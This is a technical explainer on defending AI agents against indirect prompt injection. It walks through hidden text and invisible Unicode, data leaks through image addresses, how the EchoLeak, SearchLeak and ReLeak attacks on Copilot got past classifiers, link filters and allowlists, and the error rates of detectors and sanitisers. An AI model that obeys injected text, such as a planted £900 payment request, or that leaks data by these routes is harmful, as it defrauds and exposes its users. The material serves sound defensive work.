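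*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub. After filtering, 3.4 percent contained hidden text, almost all of it in HTML comments. Some hidden markers on the site are there by design and give an agent no instructions. Rejecting every item with hidden text would discard about one in 29, so it makes more sense to remove the hidden part or show it to the user. The study's detector ignores text inside code blocks because GitHub displays it in full, and a converter should leave that text alone for the same reason.

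### Invisible characters

Plain text can also hide messages, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes invisible characters. Some control whether adjacent letters join, and others set the direction of the text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) notes that tokenizers keep certain invisible characters as distinct tokens, so a model can receive a message that the user can't see.

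An application can delete invisible characters or make them visible. *enclawed* (2026) presents a security framework for personal AI assistants that does both. The framework replaces control characters (old non-printing codes, unrelated to control tokens) with a visible symbol, and deletes zero-width characters and characters that override text direction. It is not presented as a complete defence against prompt injection.

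Normalisation is a separate step that converts variants of a character to one standard form. NFKC, a common scheme, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, so a filter has fewer spellings to look for. It does not delete zero-width characters, so an application needs to remove those as well. Some applications defend against forged turns by escaping control-token markers with full-width characters. Normalisation has to happen before this escaping, because normalising afterwards restores the genuine markers.

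These steps damage some legitimate text. Persian spelling puts a zero-width character inside many ordinary words, and several Indian scripts use such characters to control the shapes of letters. Invisible joiners hold many emoji together, so deleting them splits a family emoji into separate people. Deleting the invisible characters in the Scottish flag emoji leaves a plain black flag. NFKC normalization turns 10² into 102. These problems would be rare for an agent that reads English electricity bills but constant for one that reads Persian email.

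*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised version, raising an alert if the raw text contained invisible characters, and recording whatever normalisation removed. With that record, an application could accept a joiner in a Persian sentence but flag one inside an account number. The check needs the raw text because normalisation removes the characters it looks for.

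### How an answer can carry data out

Suppose the stranger plants text to get information instead of money, and the mailbox contains a message with the user's bank details. The agent finds the details and writes an answer that includes the markup for an image. The image's address is the name of the stranger's server followed by the bank details. When the chat program displays the answer, the browser requests the image, and the request delivers the details to the server whether or not the server sends back a picture.

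*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes this route and a variant with a clickable link, which leaks the data only if the user clicks. In both cases, the agent reads mail and writes an answer, and the user's browser sends the data, so the agent doesn't need a tool that can send anything.

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, a 2023 post, reports that Microsoft had fixed such a leak in Bing Chat and Anthropic had fixed one in Claude, while OpenAI had declined to fix one in ChatGPT. By 2025 Willison had seen these leaks in a dozen products. He calls the three conditions for them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out. Cleaning the output is meant to remove the last condition.

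Blocking all remote images stops data from leaking through them, but the agent can then no longer show the user a picture from a web page. An allowlist is less strict and lets the program load images from approved domains. For links, an application can delete the address or display it as text that can't be clicked. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon stopped a leak in its assistant Amazon Q by not rendering links at all. Users of such an assistant can't click through to a source.

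All of these methods can work by editing the answer, but the editing program must then recognise every way of writing an image or a link. With a content security policy, the web application instead sends the browser a list of the sites from which a page may load images and other material. The browser checks this list before making a request, so the form of the markup does not matter. However, the policy does not normally stop a user from following a link, and it does not affect requests made outside the browser.

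Microsoft calls these defences deterministic because they guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model writes, whereas a detector only makes the attack less likely to succeed. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a data leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route deterministically and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. The guarantee applies only to what the rule covers, a limit that mattered in Microsoft's own assistant.

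### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public information, without reproducing the attack.

The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the message along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email and put confidential details into the address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, so the employee did not have to click anything. An earlier Copilot leak, which researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July, also started with an email but worked only if the user clicked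 a link.

The attack had to get past three defences. The first was a classifier that examined the email and that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions. It missed them because they read like ordinary business correspondence addressed to a human. Converting the email to visible plain text would probably not have helped either, because the wording itself disguised the instructions.

Copilot also removed external links from its answers, but the filter recognised the usual Markdown link syntax and missed an equivalent form. The remaining defence, the content security policy, blocked images from unknown domains but allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted this service, which passed the request on to the attacker's server.

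The link filter and the policy were ordinary code and worked as written, but the filter's rule omitted a form of link, and the policy's rule allowed a service that could forward data anywhere. An allowlist is therefore only as safe as the least secure service on it. The vulnerability database GCVE reproduces Microsoft's classification of EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses, which places the fault in the handling of Copilot's answer.

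In its advisory of 11 June 2025, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and said that it had already fully mitigated the problem, that customers needed to do nothing and that nobody had exploited the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave a lower score of 7.5. Microsoft had deployed the fix on its servers in May. The advisory does not describe the fix, but Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that the patches reportedly added options to restrict external communication.

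Reddy and Gujral also predict that a strict content security policy, a list of permitted addresses, a controlled proxy for images, or human approval would have stopped the automatic leak. They expect that labelling the external text as untrusted or scanning outgoing data for secrets would have failed. They tested none of these defences, but their predictions fit the case, because most of the measures they expect to work control where a request can go.

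### Leaks after EchoLeak

A browser's policy can't block a request that starts on the provider's own servers. ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, used such a request. A hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and visit an address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the visit might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its computers.

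Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, covers one of several more Copilot leaks that came to light that year. The security company Varonis discovered it and called it SearchLeak. Microsoft rated it critical, with a score of 6.5, though TechRadar reported a score of 10. Microsoft also reported no exploitation and a complete fix. The user had to open a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link itself carried the instruction, so cleaning emails and web pages would not have removed it.

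SearchLeak also exposed a timing problem. Chat programs display an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. According to The Cyber Express' *Critical SearchLeak Flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposed Sensitive Enterprise Data*, the browser could briefly render an image, and send the request, before the sanitiser processed the text. The content security policy should have blocked the request, but it allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which fetched the image's address and forwarded the data. To avoid the timing problem, a program has to clean each piece before displaying it.

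In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another set of flaws found by Varonis, called CoSnitch. The attack used malicious web addresses, altered Copilot's persistent memory and could leak sensitive data. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch, tracked as CVE-2026-24301, on its servers. An instruction planted in memory can remain after the conversation it arrived in, and cleaning later messages does not remove it.

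The latest case is the most similar to EchoLeak. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot without a click, found by the team that had discovered EchoLeak. All three began with an unread email, which Copilot retrieved when the user asked an ordinary question (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them.

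One of the three attacks used an image, and Bing again fetched the address and passed on the data. In another, Copilot saved an office document containing a link, and the data leaked when Microsoft's background software processed the file. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a supposedly isolated environment. Microsoft's documentation said that outgoing traffic from this environment was blocked, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the block failed. Microsoft patched the interpreter on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Cato knows of no attacks on customers.

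A filter on the displayed answer could have stopped only the image route, because the other two didn't depend on what the user's screen showed. As an assistant becomes able to write files and run code, developers have to control outgoing requests from each new feature as well as from the chat window. All these cases come from researchers who demonstrated a flaw and reported it, so they show that the leaks were possible but not how often anyone attempts them.

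### A visible request in plain text

Cleaning does not remove a payment request that the stranger writes in visible, ordinary text. Suppose the email includes a polite notice, in the same type as the rest, that £900 is due, with the account number to pay. Converting the email to plain text keeps the notice because it is visible. The Unicode filter has nothing to remove because the notice contains only ordinary letters, digits and a pound sign. The email also has no links or images to strip.

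The agent reads the notice and calls the payment tool. Its answer to the user is a short confirmation, again without a link or an image. The browser loads nothing from outside, so the content security policy has nothing to block. The agent sends the money through the bank, using a tool that the user gave it to make payments.

These defences can all work correctly and still let through a plain-text email that asks the agent to pay a fake bill. Microsoft likewise warns that even a plain text file can carry an injection. Cleaning does stop the sender from hiding the request, so the user might notice it, but this helps only if the user reads the email before the agent pays. Stricter rules about form would not help, because a genuine bill has the same form.

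## How do input guardrails detect injected instructions, and how often are they wrong?

The most common kind of input guardrail is a detector. It might flag a polite, visible notice that £900 is due because of its wording, even though cleaning does not remove the notice.

### From a text to a label

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which anyone can download, is typical. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the training data combined harmless web text and ordinary requests to language models with known injections and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety rules). Meta also added injections it had generated and examples from its attempts to defeat earlier versions.

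The result is a small language model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about a hundredth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. It gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1. In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit demand to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000.

The application flags any text whose score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Model Armor, Google's hosted filter, offers three settings instead of a numeric threshold. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says the strictest setting flags text with even a slight sign of a violation and carries a high risk of false alarms, while the most lenient flags only near-certain violations. For injections, Google suggests starting with the middle setting.

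The developer also decides what happens to flagged text. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) ran Prompt Guard 2 with a threshold of 0.5 and replaced each flagged tool result with a short notice that data had been omitted. Prompt Shields, which Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes as a fine-tuned model, can scan tool results and either block an attack or only annotate it. Model Armor can also log a detection and let the text through, and Google recommends starting that way to see how much the filter would block. An application could instead show the text to the user and ask what to do with it.

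Protect AI's detector and the academic detector PIGuard are small classifiers from the same family as Prompt Guard 2. The main alternative is to send each text to a large general model, such as GPT-4o, and ask whether it contains an injection. This needs no training data, and the developer can include the user's task in the question, but every check takes longer.

### The makers' figures

Two rates describe a detector's errors. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags.

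Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 detects 97.5 percent of English attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, while the first version detected only 21.2 percent at the same rate. The two versions are much closer on a common summary measure, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, which was 98.7 percent for the first version and 99.8 percent for the second. A detector can rank texts well overall and still miss most attacks at a low false alarm rate, because a few harmless texts score as high as the attacks.

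The 97.5 percent figure comes from a private test of direct jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence about detecting instructions hidden in an email. Meta's test on AgentDojo is more relevant. With thresholds that reduced the agent's utility by 3 percent, Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2 percent of attacks and Protect AI's model prevented 22.2 percent.

Protect AI's own figures are much better. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports a detection rate of 99.74 percent on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. It gives no false alarm rate, but the accuracy (95.25 percent) and the share of alarms that were real (91.59 percent) imply that about half of the test prompts were attacks and that the model flagged about 9 percent of the harmless ones.

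The same model did far worse on attacks from other sources. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) tested it on attacks from two public benchmarks, and it detected 48.6 percent. A detection rate evidently depends on the test set as well as the detector, and it can halve when the attacks come from a different source. Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields and Google's for Model Armor give no error rates.

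### Most alarms are false

Suppose one text in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99 percent of injections but also flags 1 percent of harmless texts. In a million texts, it would flag 99 of the 100 that contain an injection and 9,999 of the 999,900 that are harmless. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 percent, would be real.

In general, if p is the share of texts that contain an injection, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

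share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising d from 99 to 100 percent in the example would add only one real alarm per million texts. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. A developer would need tens of thousands of harmless texts to measure a rate that low.

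Protect AI reported that 92 percent of its detector's alarms were real, but that figure depends on half of the test prompts being attacks. If the detector missed attacks and flagged harmless texts at the same rates, but only one text in 10,000 contained an injection, about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

Under the example's assumptions, an agent that reads 200 texts a day would raise two false alarms daily and encounter a real injection about once every 50 days. If the application blocks what it flags, the user loses about a hundred harmless texts for every attack stopped. If it asks the user each time, the user will probably have learned to click "allow" long before a real injection arrives. The rate of one injection per 10,000 texts is only an assumption, and it will be higher for someone an attacker has targeted.

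Microsoft advises developers who get too many false alarms to annotate flagged content instead of blocking it, or to exempt trusted sources from scanning, but both options give up some protection.

### Trigger words

Harmless text is much more likely to be flagged as an attack if it contains words that are common in injections. For example, Protect AI's model flags a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code, because injections often use the word "ignore". Li and Liu call this over-defence. The classifier has learned to associate certain words with attacks and gives little weight to the rest of the sentence.

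To measure how often guardrails mistake harmless text for an attack, Li and Liu built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences containing words distinctive of attacks. They found these words by comparing how often words occur in collections of attacks and of ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini then wrote sentences around one, two or three of the words, and Li and Liu checked them by hand.

Li and Liu trained their own detector, first called InjecGuard and later PIGuard, to avoid this shortcut. They trained a classifier in the usual way, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing such tokens, added these to the training data, and trained the classifier again from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7 to 12.7 percent,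 while detection rose from 76.0 to 77.4 percent. Continuing to train the existing classifier on the new texts helped much less.

The table gives Li and Liu's results in percent, with the time per text. The Prompt Guard in it is the first version.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, NotInject | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 97.1 | 73.2 | 99.1 | 15 ms |
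| Protect AI | 48.6 | 13.8 | 43.4 | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 53.2 | 9.1 | 12.4 | 710 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 787 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.1 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 7,907 ms |
| PIGuard | 77.4 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 15 ms |

PIGuard's score on NotInject is probably slightly too high, because the same language model wrote the test sentences and the extra training texts from the same prompt, so the two are likely to resemble each other. PIGuard's false alarm rate on ordinary text, 14.3 percent, is still about 14 times the 1 percent in the base-rate example.

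Meta dealt with false alarms differently, by narrowing what its detector looks for. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag a text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped a broader label, for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, because it was "too broad to be useful". In Mozilla.ai's tests, listed on its page *Prompt Guard*, the new version had a false alarm rate of 3.2 percent on NotInject and caught 97.3 percent of the attacks in Gandalf, a collection of attempts to talk a chatbot out of a password. But on a dataset from the company deepset, it scored 0.24 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. Because the detector rarely raises false alarms, this score suggests that it missed most of the attacks.

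### Speed and length

In Li and Liu's test, GPT-4o took about 500 times as long as PIGuard to judge a text. An agent that reads ten tool results to complete a task would wait a total of 0.15 seconds for PIGuard and 79 seconds for GPT-4o. The timings date from 2024, but the delay is hard to avoid on any hardware, because the agent can't safely act on a text until the check finishes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives this delay as a reason for not sending every request at Uber to a medium-sized or large reasoning model.

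Even among small filters, faster ones are less accurate. Meta's 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 19 milliseconds to check a text, compared with 92 milliseconds for the larger version, but it detects 88.7 percent of attacks instead of 97.5 percent.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) argues that the trade-off between a filter's speed and its capability has no good solution. A fast filter is less capable than the model it protects, so an attacker can disguise an instruction so that the model can decode it but the filter can't. A filter as capable as the model makes every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat offers no measurements. Li and Liu's figures give the argument only limited support, because GPT-4o detected hardly more attacks than PIGuard did, but few of those attacks may have been disguised in this way.

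Long texts are also difficult for small classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens at a time, roughly 2,000 characters of English, and Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. A web page of 5,000 tokens makes ten segments. If each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. The developer can raise the threshold to compensate, but the classifier will then miss more attacks. Splitting may also cut an injection into two halves that each look harmless, unless the segments overlap.

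Cutting off a long text is worse than splitting it. Protect AI's example code truncates each text at 512 tokens, so a developer who copies it will scan only the start of a long page and pass the rest to the agent unexamined. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for injection detection and warned that accuracy fell on longer texts, with no error message.

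### The same sentence in two emails

Better training can't remove all of these errors, because whether a message is an attack can depend on who wrote it. An email that says an invoice is overdue and gives an account number for payment is legitimate if the supplier wrote it and an attack if a stranger did. The two emails may be identical except for the digits of the account number. A detector that receives only the text has no basis for scoring them differently, so it will be wrong about one of them.

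Microsoft's example attack for Prompt Shields, a document containing a request to announce a security breach on the company blog, has this ambiguity. The request is clearly an attack if it comes from a stranger, but a security team might send the same sentence to the colleague who runs the blog. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about web pages, where an instruction in the site's official controls deserves more trust than the same instruction in a customer review.

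The stranger's request for £900 is not malicious under Meta's narrow definition, because it does not mention the agent's other instructions or try to override them. The definition makes the detector's task clearer, but it excludes the kind of attack that poses the greatest risk to an agent that pays bills.

Giving the detector more context should help. If the user asked for a summary of the week's meetings, a detector given that task can flag any attempt to act on a payment request in an email as unrelated. Model Armor can't do this because it inspects each text without the conversation history. Pal and colleagues tested a filter that uses a related kind of context, a description of the agent's purpose. It wrongly approved 4.7 percent of the requests it should have rejected, compared with 25.0 percent for a generic language model filter. But they tested messages from users and left indirect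 injection out of their threat model.

Knowing the user's task would not be enough for the detector to choose between the £84 and the £900 in the electricity bill example. The user asked the agent to pay the bill, so the email should contain a request for payment, and either amount fits the task. The detector would need a fact from outside the email, such as the supplier's real account number.

### Detectors inside agents

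A detector's error rates don't show how an agent will behave with the detector installed. Two studies from 2026 ran detectors inside complete agents, and both included the AgentDyn benchmark. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they thought AgentDojo didn't test defences hard enough. Its 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases cover shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from the material it reads, such as a request to log in before checking out. AgentDojo has few such instructions, so a filter that flagged every instruction could do well on it.

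The table combines Dhouib and colleagues' results on the open models Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B with Li and colleagues' results on GPT-4o. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and agent | Detector | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemma | None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 |
| | Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| AgentDojo, Nemotron | None | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 |
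| | Prompt Guard 2 | 49.5 | 35.2 | 5.7 |
| AgentDyn, Gemma | None | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| | Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| | Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| | Protect AI | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| | PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Prompt Guard 2 did almost no harm when there was no attack. Dhouib and colleagues ran it on five benchmarks of ordinary tool use, and Gemma's scores were the same with and without it. In AgentDojo's attack tests, the detector cut the attack success rate on Gemma by more than half, but the share of user tasks the agent completed also fell, from 64.0 percent with no defence to 42.9 percent. The application discards the whole tool result when the detector flags it, so legitimate content, such as a genuine bill, is lost along with the injected instructions.

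On AgentDojo, Dhouib and colleagues found that attacks fell by 59 percent for Gemma and 51 percent for Nemotron, less than the 81.2 percent that Meta reports. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the agents were different and Meta chose a threshold that reduced utility by 3 percent, whereas Dhouib and colleagues kept theirs at 0.5. On AgentDyn, attacks fell by less than 30 percent for both Gemma and GPT-4o.

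The InjecAgent benchmark has a basic version, in which the planted instruction stands alone, and an enhanced version, which adds a stock demand to disregard earlier instructions. Prompt Guard 2 reduced the success rate of the enhanced attacks on Nemotron from 33.7 to 0.2 percent, but that of the basic attacks only from 26.7 to 24.7 percent. Meta designed the detector to catch explicit attempts to override instructions, which the basic attacks don't contain.

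Protect AI's model and PIGuard have the opposite fault. On AgentDyn they stopped nearly every attack on GPT-4o, but the agent could complete almost no tasks, even when there was no attack. They flagged helpful instructions along with harmful ones, so the agent never received what it needed to finish. PIGuard's result shows that a detector trained to tolerate trigger words can still fail to distinguish helpful instructions from harmful ones. The failure is particularly telling because Hao Li is the lead author of both the PIGuard and AgentDyn papers.

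AgentDyn may exaggerate the damage, because the agent meets a helpful instruction in every task and real work presumably has fewer. It also has only 60 user tasks, so a single task changes benign utility by 1.7 points, and the apparent gain from Prompt Guard 2 on GPT-4o amounts to four tasks. Both studies used static attacks, and Meta warns that attackers may develop new ones specifically to get past its detector.

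Developers sometimes install a chat-safety filter in the hope that it will also catch injections. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, judges whether a message in a conversation is harmful, such as by containing hate speech or helping with a crime. An injected request to pay an invoice does neither, so it can pass the filter. In Li and Liu's test, Llama Guard 3 almost never raised a false alarm over a trigger word, but it detected only 28.3 percent of attacks.

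*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on agents that work through a computer's command line. The full benchmark has 40 tasks and 56 kinds of attack, and attacks on 19 undefended models succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average. The comparison of defences used 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, so the undefended success rate was higher, at 58.2 percent across five models. Llama Guard reduced it to 44.0 percent and Qwen Guard, a similar filter, to 43.8 percent. Adding explicit warnings against injections to the agent's instructions, without a filter, reduced it to 14.3 percent but also lowered the utility of one of the five models, Gemma-3-12B, by 16.9 points.

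## Can a filter remove the injected text and keep the rest?

If a rewriting sanitiser works, it removes only the stranger's request, and the agent still receives the £84 bill with the supplier's account number. Its false alarms should also do less harm than a blocking detector's, since each one removes a sentence instead of a whole email.

A filter needs some way to tell which commands to remove, because deleting all of them would also delete legitimate text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in AgentDojo that contains a to-do list for the week, which a filter that deleted every command would empty.

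### Writing a clean copy

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer gives a language model the user's task and an instruction to remove any injection unrelated to it. The model rewrites the tool result in the same format and briefly explains what it removed.

Wang and colleagues instead trained a small model, DataFilter, to remove the injected text. They assembled texts with and without simulated injections and paired each with a correctly filtered version, which the model learned to produce from the text and the user's task. Averaged over several benchmarks, DataFilter reduced attack success from over 40 percent to 2.2 percent and lowered utility by 1.0 percent. Wang and colleagues left out attacks that a computer search optimises against DataFilter, and they concede that the most sophisticated attacks may defeat it.

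### Deleting words from the original

A sanitiser can also cut pieces out of the original text and leave the rest unchanged. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ask a general language model whether a tool result contains an injection and have it quote any injection it finds. Ordinary code then finds the quoted words in the original and deletes them. Models often get spaces or punctuation slightly wrong when they quote, so the search allows any characters between the words.

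On AgentDojo, PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 cut the attack success rate from 54.5 percent to zero and wrongly flagged only 0.56 percent of clean tool results. Utility under attack rose from 64.3 to 72.0 percent because the agent could continue with the user's task. With the older GPT-3.5, PromptArmor flagged 11.2 percent of clean results and missed 15.7 percent of injected ones, and utility under attack fell to 51.4 percent, below that of the undefended agent.

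In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with 279 million parameters to label each token by whether it belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI system. Their sanitiser deletes the tokens that do, whether or not the instruction is malicious. They reason that data from a tool should not contain such instructions at all, so deleting harmless ones loses little. In the later version of the paper, they call this an over-approximation but say it did not harm the agent's utility.

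This choice also simplifies training. Das and colleagues trained the basic classifier on 4,000 samples of ordinary data, without attacks, in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions meant for an AI. For an extended version, they added 5,431 synthetic tool results containing injections. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, the basic version reduced the attack success rate from 34.7 percent to 5.8 percent, and the extended version reduced it to 3.5 percent. A comparable classifier that they trained to recognise malicious injections reduced the rate only to 21.9 percent, which supports their decision to look for instructions instead.

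Benign utility was 77.3 percent with the extended version and 69.1 percent without it. The difference of eight tasks is probably due to chance, but there is no sign that the deletions did harm. Das and colleagues also tested a detector that stops the agent whenever it raises an alarm, and benign utility fell to 7.2 percent.

CommandSans did less well on text unlike its training data. BIPIA, another benchmark, contains several kinds of document with planted instructions. The basic version reduced attack success from 68.5 to 5.5 percent on questions about emails, but only from 35.5 to 35.0 percent on questions about code. In the code tests, it removed the planted instruction but left the malicious code that came with it. The extended version did better than the basic one on AgentDojo but worse on BIPIA overall, where 26.5 percent of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 13.8 percent against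 the basic version.

Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack the basic version. The attackers had the agent's source code but not the classifier's weights, and could place one email in the agent's inbox. They succeeded in 2.8 percent of attempts, compared with 34.4 percent when the defence was off. Most of the successful attacks exploited the way the tokenizer splits words, and the extended version stopped all of these. One successful attack contained no direct instruction to an AI, and Das and colleagues accept that their method is not suited to such attacks.

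Das and colleagues illustrate their labelling rule with an email that asks a man named John to pay money into the sender's bank account. The rule leaves this request in place because it addresses a human, and marks only a later sentence that addresses John's email assistant. A polite notice in the electricity bill telling the customer that £900 is due also addresses a human, so CommandSans will probably leave it in place.

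Other sanitisers find the text to delete by different means. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, examine how much weight the agent's own model gives to each token as it responds. Their method requires access to the model's internal activity, so a developer who uses a hosted model cannot normally apply it. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, compare each sentence with the user's task. Their system, SONAR, uses a small model that estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Let *a* measure how far the task supports the sentence (the probability of support minus that of contradiction), and let *c* be the probability that the sentence contradicts the task. The sentence's suspicion score is

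q = z(c) + z(−a),

where z gives a value's distance from the document's average in standard deviations. SONAR deletes any sentence whose score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average score, along with closely related neighbours.

If no sentence scores that high, SONAR still deletes the most suspicious one, so even a clean document may lose a sentence. Datta and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to their tasks. The loss matters more in a bill, because the deleted sentence could contain the account number.

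### Extracting only what the task needs

An agent that looks up a contact to send an email needs only the email address, but the tool may also return a postal address and free-form comments that could contain an injection. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) therefore discard everything the agent does not need. When the agent decides to call a tool, a language model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. Once the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fit, and an instruction does not fit into a field for a date or an email address.

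The method has trouble with long text. If the user wants a summary of an email, the agent needs the whole message. For this case, Yu and colleagues show the text to a model and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, they ask the model to remove whatever prompted the call.

Using both steps, Yu and colleagues achieved some of the lowest attack success rates of any sanitiser, but benign utility dropped sharply. For Qwen3-32B, the success rate of their strongest AgentDojo attack fell from 29.8 to 0.1 percent, while benign utility fell from 83.5 to 45.4 percent. For gpt-oss-120b, benign utility fell from 61.9 to 48.5 percent. The check for tool calls caused much of Qwen's loss of utility because it often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and removed it. When they used extraction alone and let the model see the whole conversation, Qwen's benign utility was 72.2 percent.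 But extraction alone let more attacks through. On gpt-oss-120b, the strongest attack succeeded 4.5 percent of the time, or 3.6 percent when the model saw the conversation, compared with 0.5 percent when both steps were used.

### The Sanitizer and the Minimizer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer together with the Minimizer, their filter for tool-call arguments. The table shows their main results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, in percent. The detector is Protect AI's.

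| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| Blocking detector | 41.5 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Minimizer | 70.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Sanitizer | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Both filters | 58.4 | 58.6 | 0.0 |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack and lowered benign utility by nine points. A more detailed breakdown by Bhagwatkar and colleagues puts its benign utility at 67.7 percent, so the true drop may be nearer 15 points. The detector let some attacks through and halved benign utility. Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer only made the agent less useful, because the Sanitizer already stopped every attack. CaMeL, a system of tool restrictions, also stopped every attack, with a benign utility of 53.6 percent.

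The Sanitizer had similar results on other benchmarks. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations to which Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-theft attacks, it cut attack success from 56.1 percent to zero, and utility did not fall. On InjecAgent, the basic attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 69.3 percent of the time without a defence and 3.0 percent with the Sanitizer. But the extra model call takes time, and the AgentDojo attack tests on GPT-4o took about three and a half times as long with the Sanitizer.

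To find out why utility fell, Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine user tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer, even without an attack. In seven, the Sanitizer had kept everything the agent needed, but the agent made a mistake. In the other two, the Sanitizer had removed something necessary.

Their examples of such errors resemble the electricity bill case. In a task that involved paying a car-rental bill of 98.70, the Sanitizer flagged the genuine bill as unsafe. In another, it blanked out a genuine account number because the number differed from the landlord's, which the user had mentioned. These errors are hard to reconcile with the Sanitizer's reported false alarm rate of zero on AgentDojo. The prompt in the examples is worded differently from the one the paper presents as the Sanitizer's, so the examples may come from another version.

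The Minimizer uses the user's task and a description of the tool to decide which arguments are necessary. It works best against data theft, because stolen information is usually irrelevant to the task. It would not stop the £900 payment, since a payment tool needs an amount and an account number.

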